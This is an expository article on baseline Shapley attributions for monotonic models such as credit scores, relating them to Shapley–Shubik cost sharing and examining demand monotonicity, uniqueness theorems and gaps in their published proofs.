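# Baseline Shapley values and monotonic models: which monotonicity properties attributions preserve

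## What are a monotonic model and a baseline Shapley value?

The baseline Shapley value is a method for explaining a single prediction of a statistical or machine-learning model. It compares the input with a reference input and divides the difference between the two outputs among the input's features, such as income or age. The division follows a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game. A monotonic model is one whose output never falls when a particular feature rises and the other features stay fixed. Many lenders make their models monotonic and would like the explanations to match. If extra missed payments can only raise an applicant's predicted risk, it would be odd for the share of risk attributed to missed payments to shrink as their number grows.

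### Explaining one prediction

In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that turns down an application to give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. If a model made the decision, the lender has to derive those reasons from the model. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, by Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo (2022), proposes comparing the declined applicant's record with a reference record that the lender would accept, and dividing the gap in predicted risk among the features. In the paper's simulated credit-card data, one declined applicant had a predicted default probability of 29.4%, compared with 1.6% for the reference record. The gap in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of no default) was 3.24. The length of the applicant's credit history accounted for 1.93 of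 that and recent credit inquiries for 1.01, leaving about 0.30 for the other eight features.

The declined record here is the explicand $x$, the input whose prediction we want to explain. The reference record is the baseline $x'$. A feature's attribution is its share of $f(x) - f(x')$, where $f$ is the model.

If the model just adds up separate effects, the split is trivial, because each feature's share is whatever its own term changed by. Interactions are where it gets awkward. Suppose a lender scores risk in points as

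$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2 + x_1 x_2,$$

where $x_1$ counts missed payments and $x_2$ counts recent applications for credit. The applicant has one missed payment and two applications, and the baseline has none of either. The last term exists only because both features moved, so neither has an obvious claim to it.

The solution is to look at hybrid inputs, which take some feature values from the explicand and the rest from the baseline. The features that take their explicand values form a coalition, the game theory term for a set of participating players.

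| Coalition | Hybrid input | Model output |
|---|---|---|
| neither feature | (0, 0) | 0 |
| missed payments | (1, 0) | 2 |
| applications | (0, 2) | 2 |
| both features | (1, 2) | 6 |

A feature's marginal contribution is the change in output when it joins a coalition. Missed payments contribute 2 points if they join first (from 0 to 2) and 4 if they join second (from 2 to 6), so their attribution is the average, 3. Applications also contribute 2 or 4 depending on the order, so their attribution is also 3, and the two attributions add up to the output of 6. Each feature gets half of the interaction term, which is worth 2 points.

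*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) depicts the four inputs in the table as the corners of a rectangle. Two routes run along its edges from the baseline to the explicand. A feature's attribution is the average change in output along the two edges where that feature varies.

### The Shapley formula

With more features there are more orders to average over, but nothing else changes. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the payoff of a coalition $S$. List the features in some order $\pi$, and write $P_i^\pi$ for the features that come before feature $i$. The Shapley value of $i$ is its average marginal contribution over all $n!$ orders:

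$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \bigl( v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi) \bigr).$$

Many orders put the same set of features ahead of $i$, so it saves work to group them. The features in $S$ can come first in $|S|!$ arrangements, and the features left over after $i$ can follow in $(n-|S|-1)!$ arrangements. This gives the subset form, which is the one most papers print:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \bigl( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr).$$

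The fraction is the probability that a random order puts exactly the features in $S$ ahead of $i$. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for joining first, 1/6 for each of the two ways of joining second, and 1/3 for joining last. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value in the same terms, as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

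Nothing so far mentions a model. The formula turns payoffs into shares, and someone still has to decide what the payoff of a set of features is. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, call this often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. The baseline Shapley value, or BShap, makes the choice already used in the table:

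$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S}).$$

The value of a feature set $S$ is the model's output on a hybrid input that has the explicand's values for the features in $S$ and the baseline's values for the rest. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) named the method baseline Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* and showed that it generalises Shapley–Shubik, an older cost-sharing method. Other Shapley variants average over many possible values for the absent features instead of fixing one.

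The definition has practical consequences. An exact calculation needs the model's output on all $2^n$ hybrids. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, sort a credit record into six blocks of related fields, so each baseline costs them 64 model runs. They switch whole blocks for a good reason. Utilization is the card balance divided by the credit limit, and switching one of these three fields without the others would produce a record that no applicant could have. (They do not check whether combinations across blocks are plausible.)

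The choice of baseline can also change which feature contributes most, even for the same model and applicant. Sudjianto and Burakov describe a simulated applicant who has a recent serious delinquency and uses 53% of the available revolving credit. Delinquency contributes most to the gap when the applicant is compared with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, but revolving credit contributes most when the comparison is with passing applicants who have more similar delinquency histories. So any guarantee about BShap applies to a given baseline and can't be used to choose one.

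Sundararajan and Najmi list the properties that one might demand of an attribution method. BShap has these five:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the attributions for each.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the model's output gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features with interchangeable roles in the model, equal explicand values and equal baseline values get equal attributions.
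- Unit invariance: a change of units or of zero point, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves the attributions alone.

For a game in which each player is either in or out, the first four axioms single out the Shapley value. For models with continuous features they do not, and even all five allow other methods, such as integrated gradients, which adds up the model's partial derivatives along the straight line from baseline to explicand. Monotonicity gets so much attention in this literature partly because a further property is needed to distinguish between these methods.

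### Monotonic models

A model $f$ is individually monotonic in feature $i$ if

$$f(x_i, x_{\text{rest}}) \le f(x_i^*, x_{\text{rest}}) \quad \text{whenever } x_i \le x_i^*,$$

for every setting of the remaining features. The output may stay flat, but it may not drop. The toy score is individually monotonic in both features, since an extra missed payment adds $2 + x_2$ points and an extra application adds $1 + x_1$, and counts are never negative. Some features ought to push risk down, such as a long credit history. For these one can flip the sign of the feature, as Nair and colleagues did, and carry on as before.

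The words "for every setting" matter because BShap runs the model on hybrids, and some hybrids resemble no applicant in the data. A model that is monotonic for realistic applicants but not in regions of the input space without data does not meet the definition, so guarantees that rest on the definition do not cover it.

Lenders have reason to require monotonicity partly because it encodes something they already know. One more missed payment should not lower the predicted risk, and if it does in a fitted model, the likely cause is noise or a quirk of the sample. Monotonicity also matters for fairness. Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, argues that if two people are alike in every other respect, the one with more overdue payments should not get the better score. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) lists criminal sentencing, wages and medical triage as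 other areas where monotonicity is important. Nair and colleagues add that a model that violates such basic expectations cannot provide reasonable grounds to explain a refusal.

Monotonicity constraints seem to reduce accuracy only modestly. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, trained gradient-boosted trees, a standard method for tabular data, with and without constraints on five public credit data sets. He compared them on AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks defaulters above non-defaulters. The constraints lowered AUC by between almost zero and about 2.9%. The loss was typically below 0.2% on the large data sets and greatest on smaller ones with constraints on many features. In the simulated data of Nair and colleagues, the monotonic network did slightly better on unseen cases than the unconstrained one, with an AUC of 0.797 against 0.787. That is a single simulated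 data set, but the result is plausible because a correct constraint can keep a model from fitting noise.

### Three questions under one word

When a model is monotonic, asking whether "the attributions are monotonic" can mean at least three different things, so a single yes or no may not be enough. We can use the toy score to tell them apart.

Suppose the applicant misses a second payment, so the explicand moves from (1, 2) to (2, 2) and the score rises from 6 to 10. The attribution for missed payments rises from 3 to 6. Demand monotonicity requires that a feature's attribution never falls when only that feature's value increases, provided the model is monotonic in the feature. The attribution for applications also rises, from 3 to 4, although the number of applications has not changed, but demand monotonicity places no condition on that. Average individual monotonicity is a weaker requirement: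 the attribution must not be negative when the feature is at or above its baseline.

When we compare two features for the same applicant, the model may have a built-in ranking. For example, a payment more than two months late should count for more than one between one and two months late. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?*, point out that if a model gets this backwards, customers with a shorter delay could improve their score by paying even later. Whether the attributions respect the ranking depends on whether we compare total attributions or attributions per unit of change. In the toy example, both features have an attribution of 3, but missed payments moved by one unit and applications by two, so the attributions per unit are 3 and 1.5.

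The model can also change while the applicant stays the same. If the lender refits the score and the interaction term doubles, the model becomes $2x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$. Missed payments now contribute 2 or 6 points instead of 2 or 4, and their attribution rises from 3 to 4. Strong monotonicity, often called consistency in machine learning, requires that a feature whose marginal contributions are all at least as large in the new model gets at least as large an attribution. Neither model has to be monotonic for this to apply. As *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) states, the Shapley value is the only symmetric and efficient way of sharing payoffs that satisfies strong monotonicity.

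Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, ask all three questions about FinBERT, a language model that rates the tone of financial text. With the rest of the sentence fixed, the word "strong" gets an attribution of 0.95 and "stable" gets 0.57. Within one sentence about Tesla, "gross margin" gets 0.12 and "earnings" gets 0.04. In a sentence about Amazon, "earnings" gets 0.36, but it gets 0.61 in the same sentence about Coca-Cola. Chen and Guo treat the two company names as defining two different models. They prove that BShap satisfies their version of each requirement. But for the comparison between two features, their version uses total attributions rather than attributions per unit, so it does not answer the question for counts of late payments.

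### From the game to the model

The classical theorems concern the payoff function $v$, which only assigns a number to each coalition. Feature values are not inputs to $v$, so "raise the number of missed payments" has no meaning within a single game. Sundararajan and Najmi stress that $v$ is distinct from the model $f$, and a theorem about $v$ has implications for $f$ only if $v$ inherits the relevant property.

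Take the game theorists' own monotonicity axiom, in the form given in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026): if no marginal contribution of player $i$ is negative, then the value of $i$ is not negative. The Shapley value satisfies this, being an average of marginal contributions. To use it for a lender's model, one needs to know that a monotonic $f$ produces a $v$ of the right kind. With BShap it does, because the two hybrids in each marginal contribution differ only in feature $i$:

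$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = f(x_i;\, x_S;\, x'_{\text{rest}}) - f(x'_i;\, x_S;\, x'_{\text{rest}}).$$

If $f$ is monotonic in feature $i$, the right-hand side cannot be negative for any $S$ when $x_i \ge x'_i$, and cannot be positive when $x_i < x'_i$. The dummy property also carries over, since all of these differences are zero for a feature with no effect on $f$.

With other payoffs, a feature that has no effect on the model $f$ is not always a dummy player. Suppose $f$ uses only missed payments, in a population where people who miss payments also tend to apply for more credit. Let $v(S)$ be the average prediction among people who share the applicant's values for the features in $S$. Learning how many applications someone has made then shifts the average, because applications are correlated with missed payments, so applications can receive a non-zero attribution even though the model doesn't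 use them. This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because applications are not a dummy player in this game.

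## How is the baseline Shapley value related to Shapley–Shubik cost sharing?

BShap generalises the Shapley–Shubik method, a cost-sharing rule that economists studied for decades before anyone applied it to machine-learning models. Demand monotonicity comes from their work, as does the theorem used to support the claim that BShap is the only method with a certain set of properties.

### Dividing a joint bill

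In a cost-sharing problem, each user $i$ demands a quantity $x_i$ of a good or service, and a function $C$ gives the cost of meeting all the demands together. Moulin and Vohra (2003), in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, use a standard model in which serving nobody costs nothing and extra demand never lowers the total cost. A cost-sharing method turns the demands and the cost function into a bill for each user. The bills must add up to $C(x)$, and none may be negative. The ban on negative bills causes problems later, when the theorems are applied to models instead of bills.

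Suppose two towns share a water supply that costs $10\sqrt{q}$ for $q$ megalitres a day. Town A wants 9 megalitres and Town B wants 16. On their own, Town A would pay 30 and Town B 40. Together they need 25 megalitres, which cost 50, so sharing saves them 20. They then have to decide how to divide the saving.

In *Incentives, Decentralized Control, the Assignment of Joint Costs and Internal Pricing* (1962), the economist Martin Shubik examined what goes wrong when a firm steers managers by their department's share of joint costs and its accounting conventions are poor. He later recalled, in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs* (1984), that he had proposed reinterpreting Shapley's axioms as accounting conventions. Efficiency, for example, matches the accountant's wish for the books to balance. He had in mind decisions such as whether to close a department or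 drop a product line. Some economists asked why anyone should assign overheads at all, and Shubik replied that this was no objection unless they had a better alternative for the purpose.

The Shapley formula requires a payoff for each coalition, and the natural choice is its stand-alone cost, the cost of serving only that coalition. Moulin (2002), in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, describes the Shapley–Shubik method as the Shapley formula applied to these costs. In the example, Town A adds 30 to the cost if it is served first and 10 if it is served second (from 40 to 50), so it pays the average, 20. Town B adds 40 if first and 20 if second, so it pays 30. Each town pays 10 less than it would alone. With two users, the method always splits the saving equally, however different their demands are.

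Shapley–Shubik cost sharing is different from the Shapley–Shubik power index, which Shapley and Shubik published in 1954 to measure voting power. In the power index, a coalition's payoff is 1 if it has enough votes to pass a motion and 0 if it doesn't. If three shareholders have 50, 49 and 1 votes and a motion needs 51, the index is 2/3 for the largest shareholder and 1/6 for each of the others. The arithmetic is the same as for the water bill, but voters don't demand quantities of anything, so demand monotonicity doesn't apply.

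Shubik's one regret about his 1962 paper was that he had not stressed enough that the game must be tailored to the situation before anyone computes a value. Choosing the payoff raises the same problem for models.

### Asking for more and paying less

In cost sharing, demand monotonicity means that a user who asks for more never pays less. The Shapley–Shubik method has this property. If Town A raises its order from 9 to 16 megalitres, its bill rises from 20 to about 28.3. Demand monotonicity still allows Town B's bill to fall from 30 to about 28.3, even though Town B's order hasn't changed.

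A reasonable-looking rule can easily fail the test. Suppose the engineers increase the supply in stages: first half of Town A's order, then all of Town B's, then the rest of Town A's. Each town pays the cost its own stages add. Suppose also that the only cost is a treatment plant, priced at 100, which becomes necessary once both towns draw at least 10 megalitres.

If both towns order 10, the plant becomes necessary in the last stage, when Town A goes from 5 to 10, so Town A pays 100. If Town A orders 20 instead, it already has 10 after the first stage, so the plant becomes necessary when Town B's water comes on. Town B then pays 100 and Town A pays nothing. Town A can therefore avoid its whole bill by ordering water it may not need.

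A department head in a firm could do the same with computer time or warehouse space. Shubik wanted managers' rewards to rise with the value of their decisions to the organisation, but a rule like this one would reward waste. Town B could also object that it is unfair to have to pay 100 because its neighbour demanded too much.

### From four axioms to random orders

Demand monotonicity alone rules out few cost-sharing methods, so economists combined it with other conditions. Additivity means that if the total cost is the sum of two parts, such as pipes and pumps, each user's bill is the sum of their bills for the parts. Dummy means that a user whose demand never adds to the cost pays nothing.

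Requiring Dummy is a substantive choice. Moulin and Vohra give the example of the post office, which charges the same for rural and urban mail although rural mail costs more to deliver. An alternative principle is that users with equal demands should pay the same, however asymmetric the cost function is. No method can satisfy both this principle and Dummy.

Moulin and Vohra cite a theorem by the economist Yun-Tong Wang that, when demands are whole numbers, every method satisfying both additivity and dummy is an average of path methods. A path method starts from zero demand and raises one user's demand at a time until all demands are met, and each user pays for the increases in cost along their own steps. The path can't depend on the cost function. The staged rule for the two towns is a path method, and it fails demand monotonicity, so we need more conditions to exclude rules like it.

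Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, which appeared in a journal in 1999, supplied them. They added demand monotonicity and scale invariance (a change of units leaves the bills alone). Only the random-order methods satisfy all four conditions. A random-order method serves one user in full, then the next user in full, and so on, and averages the resulting bills over different orders with fixed weights. (With other pairs of conditions, Friedman and Moulin arrive at two rival methods, Aumann–Shapley pricing and serial cost sharing.)

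The paths have to serve each user in full, as two failed alternatives show. The staged rule is scale invariant, since half an order is half an order in any unit, but it violates demand monotonicity. Another rule serves a set amount first, say 5 units of Town A's order, then all of Town B's, then the rest of Town A's. It is demand monotonic but not scale invariant. With the original square-root cost and orders of 9 and 16 megalitres, Town A pays about 26.5 if the 5 units are megalitres and about 10.7 if they are kilolitres.

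Serving each user in full avoids both problems. "In full" means the same thing in every unit, and a larger order makes Town A's turn longer without changing where it starts. This example isn't a proof, since there are many other paths to exclude, but it shows what each condition does.

With two users, a random-order method has just one free number, the weight $w$ on serving Town A first. In the original example, Town A pays

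$$30w + 10(1-w) = 10 + 20w,$$

which can be anything from 10 to 30. All of these methods are demand monotonic, including the two extremes that always serve the same town first.

When the two towns place equal orders, symmetry determines the weight $w$. Suppose both order 16 megalitres. Serving either town alone would cost 40, and adding the second costs about 16.6 more. Town A pays $40w + 16.6(1-w)$ and Town B pays $16.6w + 40(1-w)$. Their roles are interchangeable, so their bills must be equal, which requires $w = 1/2$. Scale invariance extends the result to unequal orders, because we can choose separate units for the two towns that turn any pair of positive orders into 16 and 16.

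The argument for more users is similar. Choose units so that every demand is 1, and let the cost be the product of the quantities demanded by the users in some group $T$. The cost stays at zero until the last member of $T$ is served, so in any given order that member pays the whole cost of 1. By symmetry, each member of $T$ must pay $1/|T|$ on average. Random-order bills depend only on stand-alone costs, and any list of stand-alone costs is a weighted sum of the costs from such products. Additivity therefore fixes every bill, and the result is the Shapley value, with equal weights on all $n!$ orders. (With four or more users, some unequal weights also pass the test, but they lead to exactly the same bills.)

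### Turning a model into a bill

The translation from cost sharing to attribution is mostly a change of vocabulary.

| Cost sharing | Explaining a prediction |
|---|---|
| user | feature |
| quantity demanded | explicand value |
| no demand | baseline value |
| joint cost | model output |
| stand-alone cost of a group | output on a hybrid input |
| bill | attribution |

If the baseline is zero, no explicand value is negative and the model is non-decreasing in every feature, the attribution problem is already a cost-sharing problem. The toy credit score, $2x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, is an example. We could read the score as the cost of supplying one unit to the first user and two to the second, and the attributions of 3 and 3 as the users' shares of that cost.

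Most attribution problems are more complicated. The baseline may be a typical approved applicant, the explicand may be above it on some features and below it on others, and the model's output may fall as well as rise when a feature increases. Sundararajan and Najmi handle these cases with a reduction theorem. They argue that for any attribution method that satisfies linearity and unit invariance, and any model with bounded derivatives, the attributions are the difference between the cost shares in two cost-sharing problems.

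The first step is to measure each feature by its distance from the baseline, in the direction of the explicand. If $y_i$ is the original feature, the new one is

$$z_i = c_i\,(y_i - x'_i), \qquad c_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_i \ge x'_i \\ -1 & \text{if } x_i < x'_i. \end{cases}$$

The baseline becomes 0 and the explicand becomes $|x_i - x'_i|$, which can serve as a demand. For instance, an income 20,000 below the baseline becomes a shortfall of 20,000. We rewrite the model to accept the new features and call it $g$. Unit invariance guarantees that the attributions stay the same.

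The printed proof chooses $c_i$ by the sign of $x_i$ alone, which must be a slip for the sign of $x_i - x'_i$. If the explicand value is 1 and the baseline value is 3, the printed rule leaves the feature unflipped and produces a demand of −2. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) use the sign of $x_i - x'_i$ for the same step in a proof in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*.

The second step deals with models that go down. Let $p$ be the lowest value that any partial derivative of $g$ takes (strictly, the infimum). If $p$ is zero or positive, $g$ is already a cost function, up to a constant. If it is negative, add a ramp steep enough to cancel the worst decline:

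$$g_2(z) = -p \sum_i z_i, \qquad g_1(z) = g(z) + g_2(z).$$

Both $g_1$ and $g_2$ are non-decreasing, and $g = g_1 - g_2$. By linearity, the attributions for $g$ are those for $g_1$ minus those for $g_2$. The derivatives must be bounded because otherwise there might be no finite ramp that is steep enough.

As a check, let $f(y_1, y_2) = y_1 y_2$, with explicand (2, 1) and baseline (0, 3). The output goes from 0 to 2. If the first feature switches to its explicand value first, the output rises to 6, then falls to 2 when the second switches. If the second feature switches first, the output stays at 0, then rises to 2 when the first switches. BShap averages each feature's changes over the two orders, giving the first feature $(6+2)/2 = 4$ and the second $(-4+0)/2 = -2$.

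We can also compute these attributions through cost sharing. The second feature is below its baseline, so we flip it: $z_1 = y_1$ and $z_2 = 3 - y_2$. The rewritten model is $g(z) = z_1(3 - z_2)$, and both demands are 2. Its steepest decline is −2, in the direction of $z_2$ when $z_1 = 2$, so the ramp is $g_2 = 2z_1 + 2z_2$ and the other cost function is $g_1 = 5z_1 + 2z_2 - z_1z_2$. The Shapley–Shubik cost shares are 8 and 2 for $g_1$, and 4 and 4 for $g_2$. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives 4 and −2, as before.

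The original model in this example needed the ramp even though it is monotonic in both features for non-negative inputs. Flipping a feature turns a rising effect into a falling one, so even a fully monotonic model can become non-monotonic when one feature is below its baseline.

### The uniqueness theorem

Sundararajan and Najmi report a corollary from Friedman and Moulin's paper that Shapley–Shubik is the only cost-sharing method that satisfies efficiency, linearity, dummy, scale invariance, demand monotonicity and symmetry, under some technical conditions that Sundararajan and Najmi omit. The reduction is meant to carry this result over to attribution. BShap should then be the only method that satisfies these six conditions for all attribution problems, again under technical conditions.

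Sundararajan and Najmi's own statement for BShap lists only five conditions, without efficiency. Read literally, it is false. Doubling every BShap attribution gives a different method that is still linear, symmetric, unit invariant and demand monotonic, and still gives zero to dummy features, but its attributions add up to twice the gap between the two predictions. Sundararajan and Najmi include efficiency in their framing of the attribution problem, so they probably took it for granted.

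Someone who accepts all six conditions is left with BShap, because any other baseline method, including integrated gradients, violates at least one of them. But the theorem supports BShap less strongly than it may seem to. Demand monotonicity alone does not single out BShap. A lender could always switch missed payments first and then the remaining features in a fixed order, and the attributions would still be demand monotonic. Symmetry excludes this method. The conditions also have to hold across all models, including artificial ones like the products above. For a given model the competing methods may well agree, and for a purely additive model they do.

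The case for demand monotonicity is also different for attribution. Without it, Town A might pad its order to save money, but a feature in a credit model isn't charged anything, so the argument from incentives mostly doesn't apply. The remaining argument is that violating the property can mislead people who read the explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi point out, in discussing a method that violates it, that a person who sees a feature's attribution fall as its value rises may conclude that the model is not monotonic when it is. That seems a good enough reason to want the property, though not obviously a good enough reason to reject every method that lacks it.

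### A gap in the proof

Lundstrom and colleagues found a problem with applying cost-sharing theorems to models. The theorems assume that cost shares are never negative. Attributions can't be guaranteed non-negative, because they must add up to the change in the model's output, which can be a decrease. The reduction to cost sharing splits a model into two non-decreasing functions but doesn't show that the attribution method gives non-negative attributions for them, and linearity and unit invariance don't ensure this.

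Lundstrom and colleagues' counterexample to the reduction theorem has a single feature, whose attribution is $f(x') - f(x)$, the change in output with the wrong sign. This method is linear and unit invariant, but for an increasing function it gives a negative number, which can't be a cost share. The reduction theorem is therefore false as stated. In the main text, they raise this objection against the uniqueness claim for integrated gradients, but Sundararajan and Najmi's proof for BShap relies on the same reduction, so it has the same gap.

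The gap probably matters little for BShap, because demand monotonicity nearly fills it. If a feature gets zero attribution whenever its explicand value equals its baseline value, and the model is non-decreasing in that feature, then demand monotonicity prevents the attribution from falling below zero as the explicand value rises above the baseline. This rules out the wrong-sign method.

A more elaborate method, which Lundstrom and colleagues built as a counterexample to a similar uniqueness claim in another paper, also violates demand monotonicity. Its path goes all the way around the rectangle between baseline and explicand, then follows the diagonal to the explicand. The method satisfies efficiency, linearity, dummy and unit invariance. For $f = x_1 x_2^2$, with both features going from 0 to 1, it attributes −2/3 to the first feature and 5/3 to the second. If the first feature had stayed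 at 0, its attribution would have been 0. Its attribution therefore falls as the feature rises, although the model is non-decreasing in that feature.

For polynomial models, the other conditions imply that an unchanged feature gets zero attribution. We can measure the feature from its baseline, so that its baseline and explicand values are both 0. Suppose a term of the polynomial contains the feature to the power $k$. If we switch to a unit half as large, the feature's value is still 0, but the rewritten term is the old one multiplied by $2^{-k}$. The term's attribution must stay the same by unit invariance and shrink by the factor $2^{-k}$ by linearity, so it must be zero. Terms without the feature contribute nothing, by dummy. For other models, some extra assumption seems necessary, such as that attributions vary continuously with the model. It may be among the technical conditions that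 Sundararajan and Najmi leave out.

Lundstrom and colleagues prefer to add the missing condition explicitly, and call it non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no attribution be negative if the model's output never falls as the features move from their baseline values towards their explicand values. They prove the reduction theorem from this condition, linearity and unit invariance, so the cost-sharing results apply again. BShap satisfies the condition because none of its marginal contributions can be negative for such a model, so the repaired theorem still singles out BShap.

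## If the model's output rises with a feature, does that feature's attribution rise too?

With BShap, raising the feature never lowers its attribution, provided the baseline and the other features stay the same. This property is called demand monotonicity and comes from cost sharing. Chen proves it for BShap directly from the Shapley formula. The proof is short, and small variations on it show which sign an attribution must have and whether it levels off when the model's output does.

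### The proof

Suppose the model $f$ is individually monotonic in feature $i$, and the feature's explicand value rises from $x_i$ to $x_i^*$. Each term in the Shapley formula compares a hybrid that has feature $i$ at its explicand value with one that has it at its baseline value. Only the former hybrid changes, so when we subtract the old attribution from the new one, the latter cancels:

$$\phi_i(x^*) - \phi_i(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w(S)\,\bigl( f(x_i^*;\, x_S;\, x'_{\text{rest}}) - f(x_i;\, x_S;\, x'_{\text{rest}}) \bigr),$$

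where $w(S) = |S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!/n!$ is the usual Shapley weight. The two inputs inside the brackets differ only in feature $i$, so no bracket can be negative. Neither can their weighted average.

In the toy credit score, $2x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, a second missed payment took the attribution for missed payments from 3 to 6. That rise of 3 is the average of two increases, one for each term of the sum:

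| Applications | Score with one missed payment | Score with two | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 (explicand) | 6 | 10 | 4 |

The score itself rises by 4, since the applicant really does have two applications. The remaining point goes to applications.

A context sets each of the other features to either its explicand value or its baseline value. In each context, the model's output is a curve that depends on feature $i$ alone. The attribution, as a function of $x_i$, is the weighted average of these curves, shifted up or down so that it is zero at the baseline value. So if every curve rises, the attribution rises with $x_i$ too.

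### Where the model has to be monotonic

The proof needs individual monotonicity to hold only in the $2^{n-1}$ contexts that arise with $n$ features, or 512 for a model with ten features. Suppose missed payments lowered the predicted risk in the toy score for people with exactly one application. The model would no longer be monotonic, but the guarantee would still hold for an applicant with two applications and a baseline of none, because every hybrid has either two applications or none.

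If the score falls as a feature rises in a context that counts, the feature's attribution can fall too, even if the applicant is far from that context. Suppose the model had learned that a second missed payment lowers the score by 5 among people with no applications. The increases in the table would then be −5 and 4, and the attribution for missed payments would fall by half a point, even though the actual applicant's score would still rise by 4. A lender who checks monotonicity only on real applicants could miss this, whereas a constraint built into the model also covers the hybrids.

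A feature's attribution can rise even if the model's output falls with that feature for one combination of the other features' values, because other combinations may outweigh it. A rising attribution therefore doesn't prove that the model is monotonic.

### The sign of an attribution

Average individual monotonicity (no negative attribution for a monotonic feature at or above its baseline) follows by the argument that ruled out the wrong-sign method. The attribution is zero when the feature is at its baseline value, and it can't fall as the feature rises. BShap always gives zero at the baseline because switching a feature between two equal values doesn't change the model's output.

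Sundararajan and Najmi suggest giving the baseline the same values as the applicant for features that nobody can change, such as age. These features then receive zero attribution, so the explanation covers only features the applicant could change.

Chen states as a theorem that, for any baseline method, demand monotonicity implies average individual monotonicity. The printed proof starts from the whole baseline, but demand monotonicity allows only one feature to move, so the proof covers only explicands that differ from the baseline in a single feature. Starting instead from the explicand with only the feature in question set to its baseline value repairs the proof, provided the method gives that feature zero attribution there. Sundararajan and Najmi mention this extra requirement when they derive the same property. BShap meets the requirement, so Chen's conclusion about BShap stands.

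When a feature's value is below its baseline, the sign of its attribution reverses. For example, suppose the toy score's baseline is three missed payments and no applications, and the applicant still has one missed payment and two applications. Switching missed payments from 3 to 1 lowers the score by 4 with no applications (from 6 to 2) and by 8 with two (from 14 to 6). The attribution for missed payments is −6, and the attribution for applications is 6.

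If this applicant misses another payment, the attribution for missed payments rises from −6 to −3, as demand monotonicity requires, but its absolute size halves. Software that ranks features by absolute size would therefore show missed payments becoming less important as they accumulate. The applicant is now closer to the baseline, so this isn't exactly wrong, but it is easy to misread.

Non-decreasing positivity, the condition that Lundstrom and colleagues added to repair the reduction to cost sharing, covers cases where some features are above the baseline and others are below it. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, prove it for BShap using routes from the baseline to the explicand along which no feature reverses direction. Each switch of a feature lies on such a route, which runs from the baseline to the hybrid before the switch,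 makes the switch, and then continues to the explicand.

This condition is convenient when the applicant has more missed payments than the baseline and a shorter credit history. If risk rises with missed payments and falls with length of history, both differences push risk up along the route, so neither attribution can be negative. We don't have to flip any features first. However, the condition concerns all the features together, whereas average individual monotonicity still gives the sign of the attribution for missed payments when the model is not monotonic in any other feature.

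### A minimum with a negative attribution

Sundararajan and Najmi discuss the model $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with explicand (5, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The preprint of their paper gives the BShap attributions as 2.5 and −1.5. Neither figure can be right, because the minimum is zero unless both features have switched:

| Coalition | Hybrid input | Model output | Minimum of the features present |
|---|---|---|---|
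| neither feature | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 (by convention) |
| feature 1 | (5, 0) | 0 | 5 |
| feature 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| both features | (5, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Each feature contributes 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so both attributions are 0.5.

The last column, which drops an absent feature from the minimum instead of setting it to 0, reproduces the printed figures. Feature 1 contributes 5 or 0, which averages 2.5, and feature 2 contributes 1 or −4, which averages −1.5. The preprint describes the first variable as trying to increase the minimum and the second as trying to decrease it. That description fits the last column, where adding feature 2 lowers the payoff from 5 to 1, but not BShap.

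We could have spotted the error without calculating anything, because the minimum never falls when either input rises and both inputs are above their baselines, so a negative attribution is impossible. Dropping a feature from a minimum has the same effect as setting it very high, so feature 2 looks as if it had come down to 1 from a higher value. But no single baseline produces the whole column. For feature 1 alone to give 5 and feature 2 alone to give 1, both baseline values would have to be at least 1, and the empty coalition's payoff would then be at least 1 instead of 0.

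The mistaken figures also illustrate the gap in Chen's proof. Under the dropping rule, feature 2's attribution rises with its value. At $x_2 = 0$, the feature would contribute 0 or −5, for an average of −2.5, and at $x_2 = 1$ its attribution is −1.5. So the rule is demand monotonic here, but it still gives a negative attribution to a feature above its baseline, because the attribution at the baseline is −2.5 instead of zero.

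### What happens to the other features

Demand monotonicity says nothing about the features that stay put. With two features, the attribution of feature 2 is

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl(f(x'_1, x_2) - f(x'_1, x'_2)\bigr) + \tfrac12\bigl(f(x_1, x_2) - f(x_1, x'_2)\bigr),$$

and only the second half depends on $x_1$. If a higher $x_1$ makes feature 2 matter more, the attribution of feature 2 rises, as it did for applications in the toy score. If a higher $x_1$ makes feature 2 matter less, its attribution falls.

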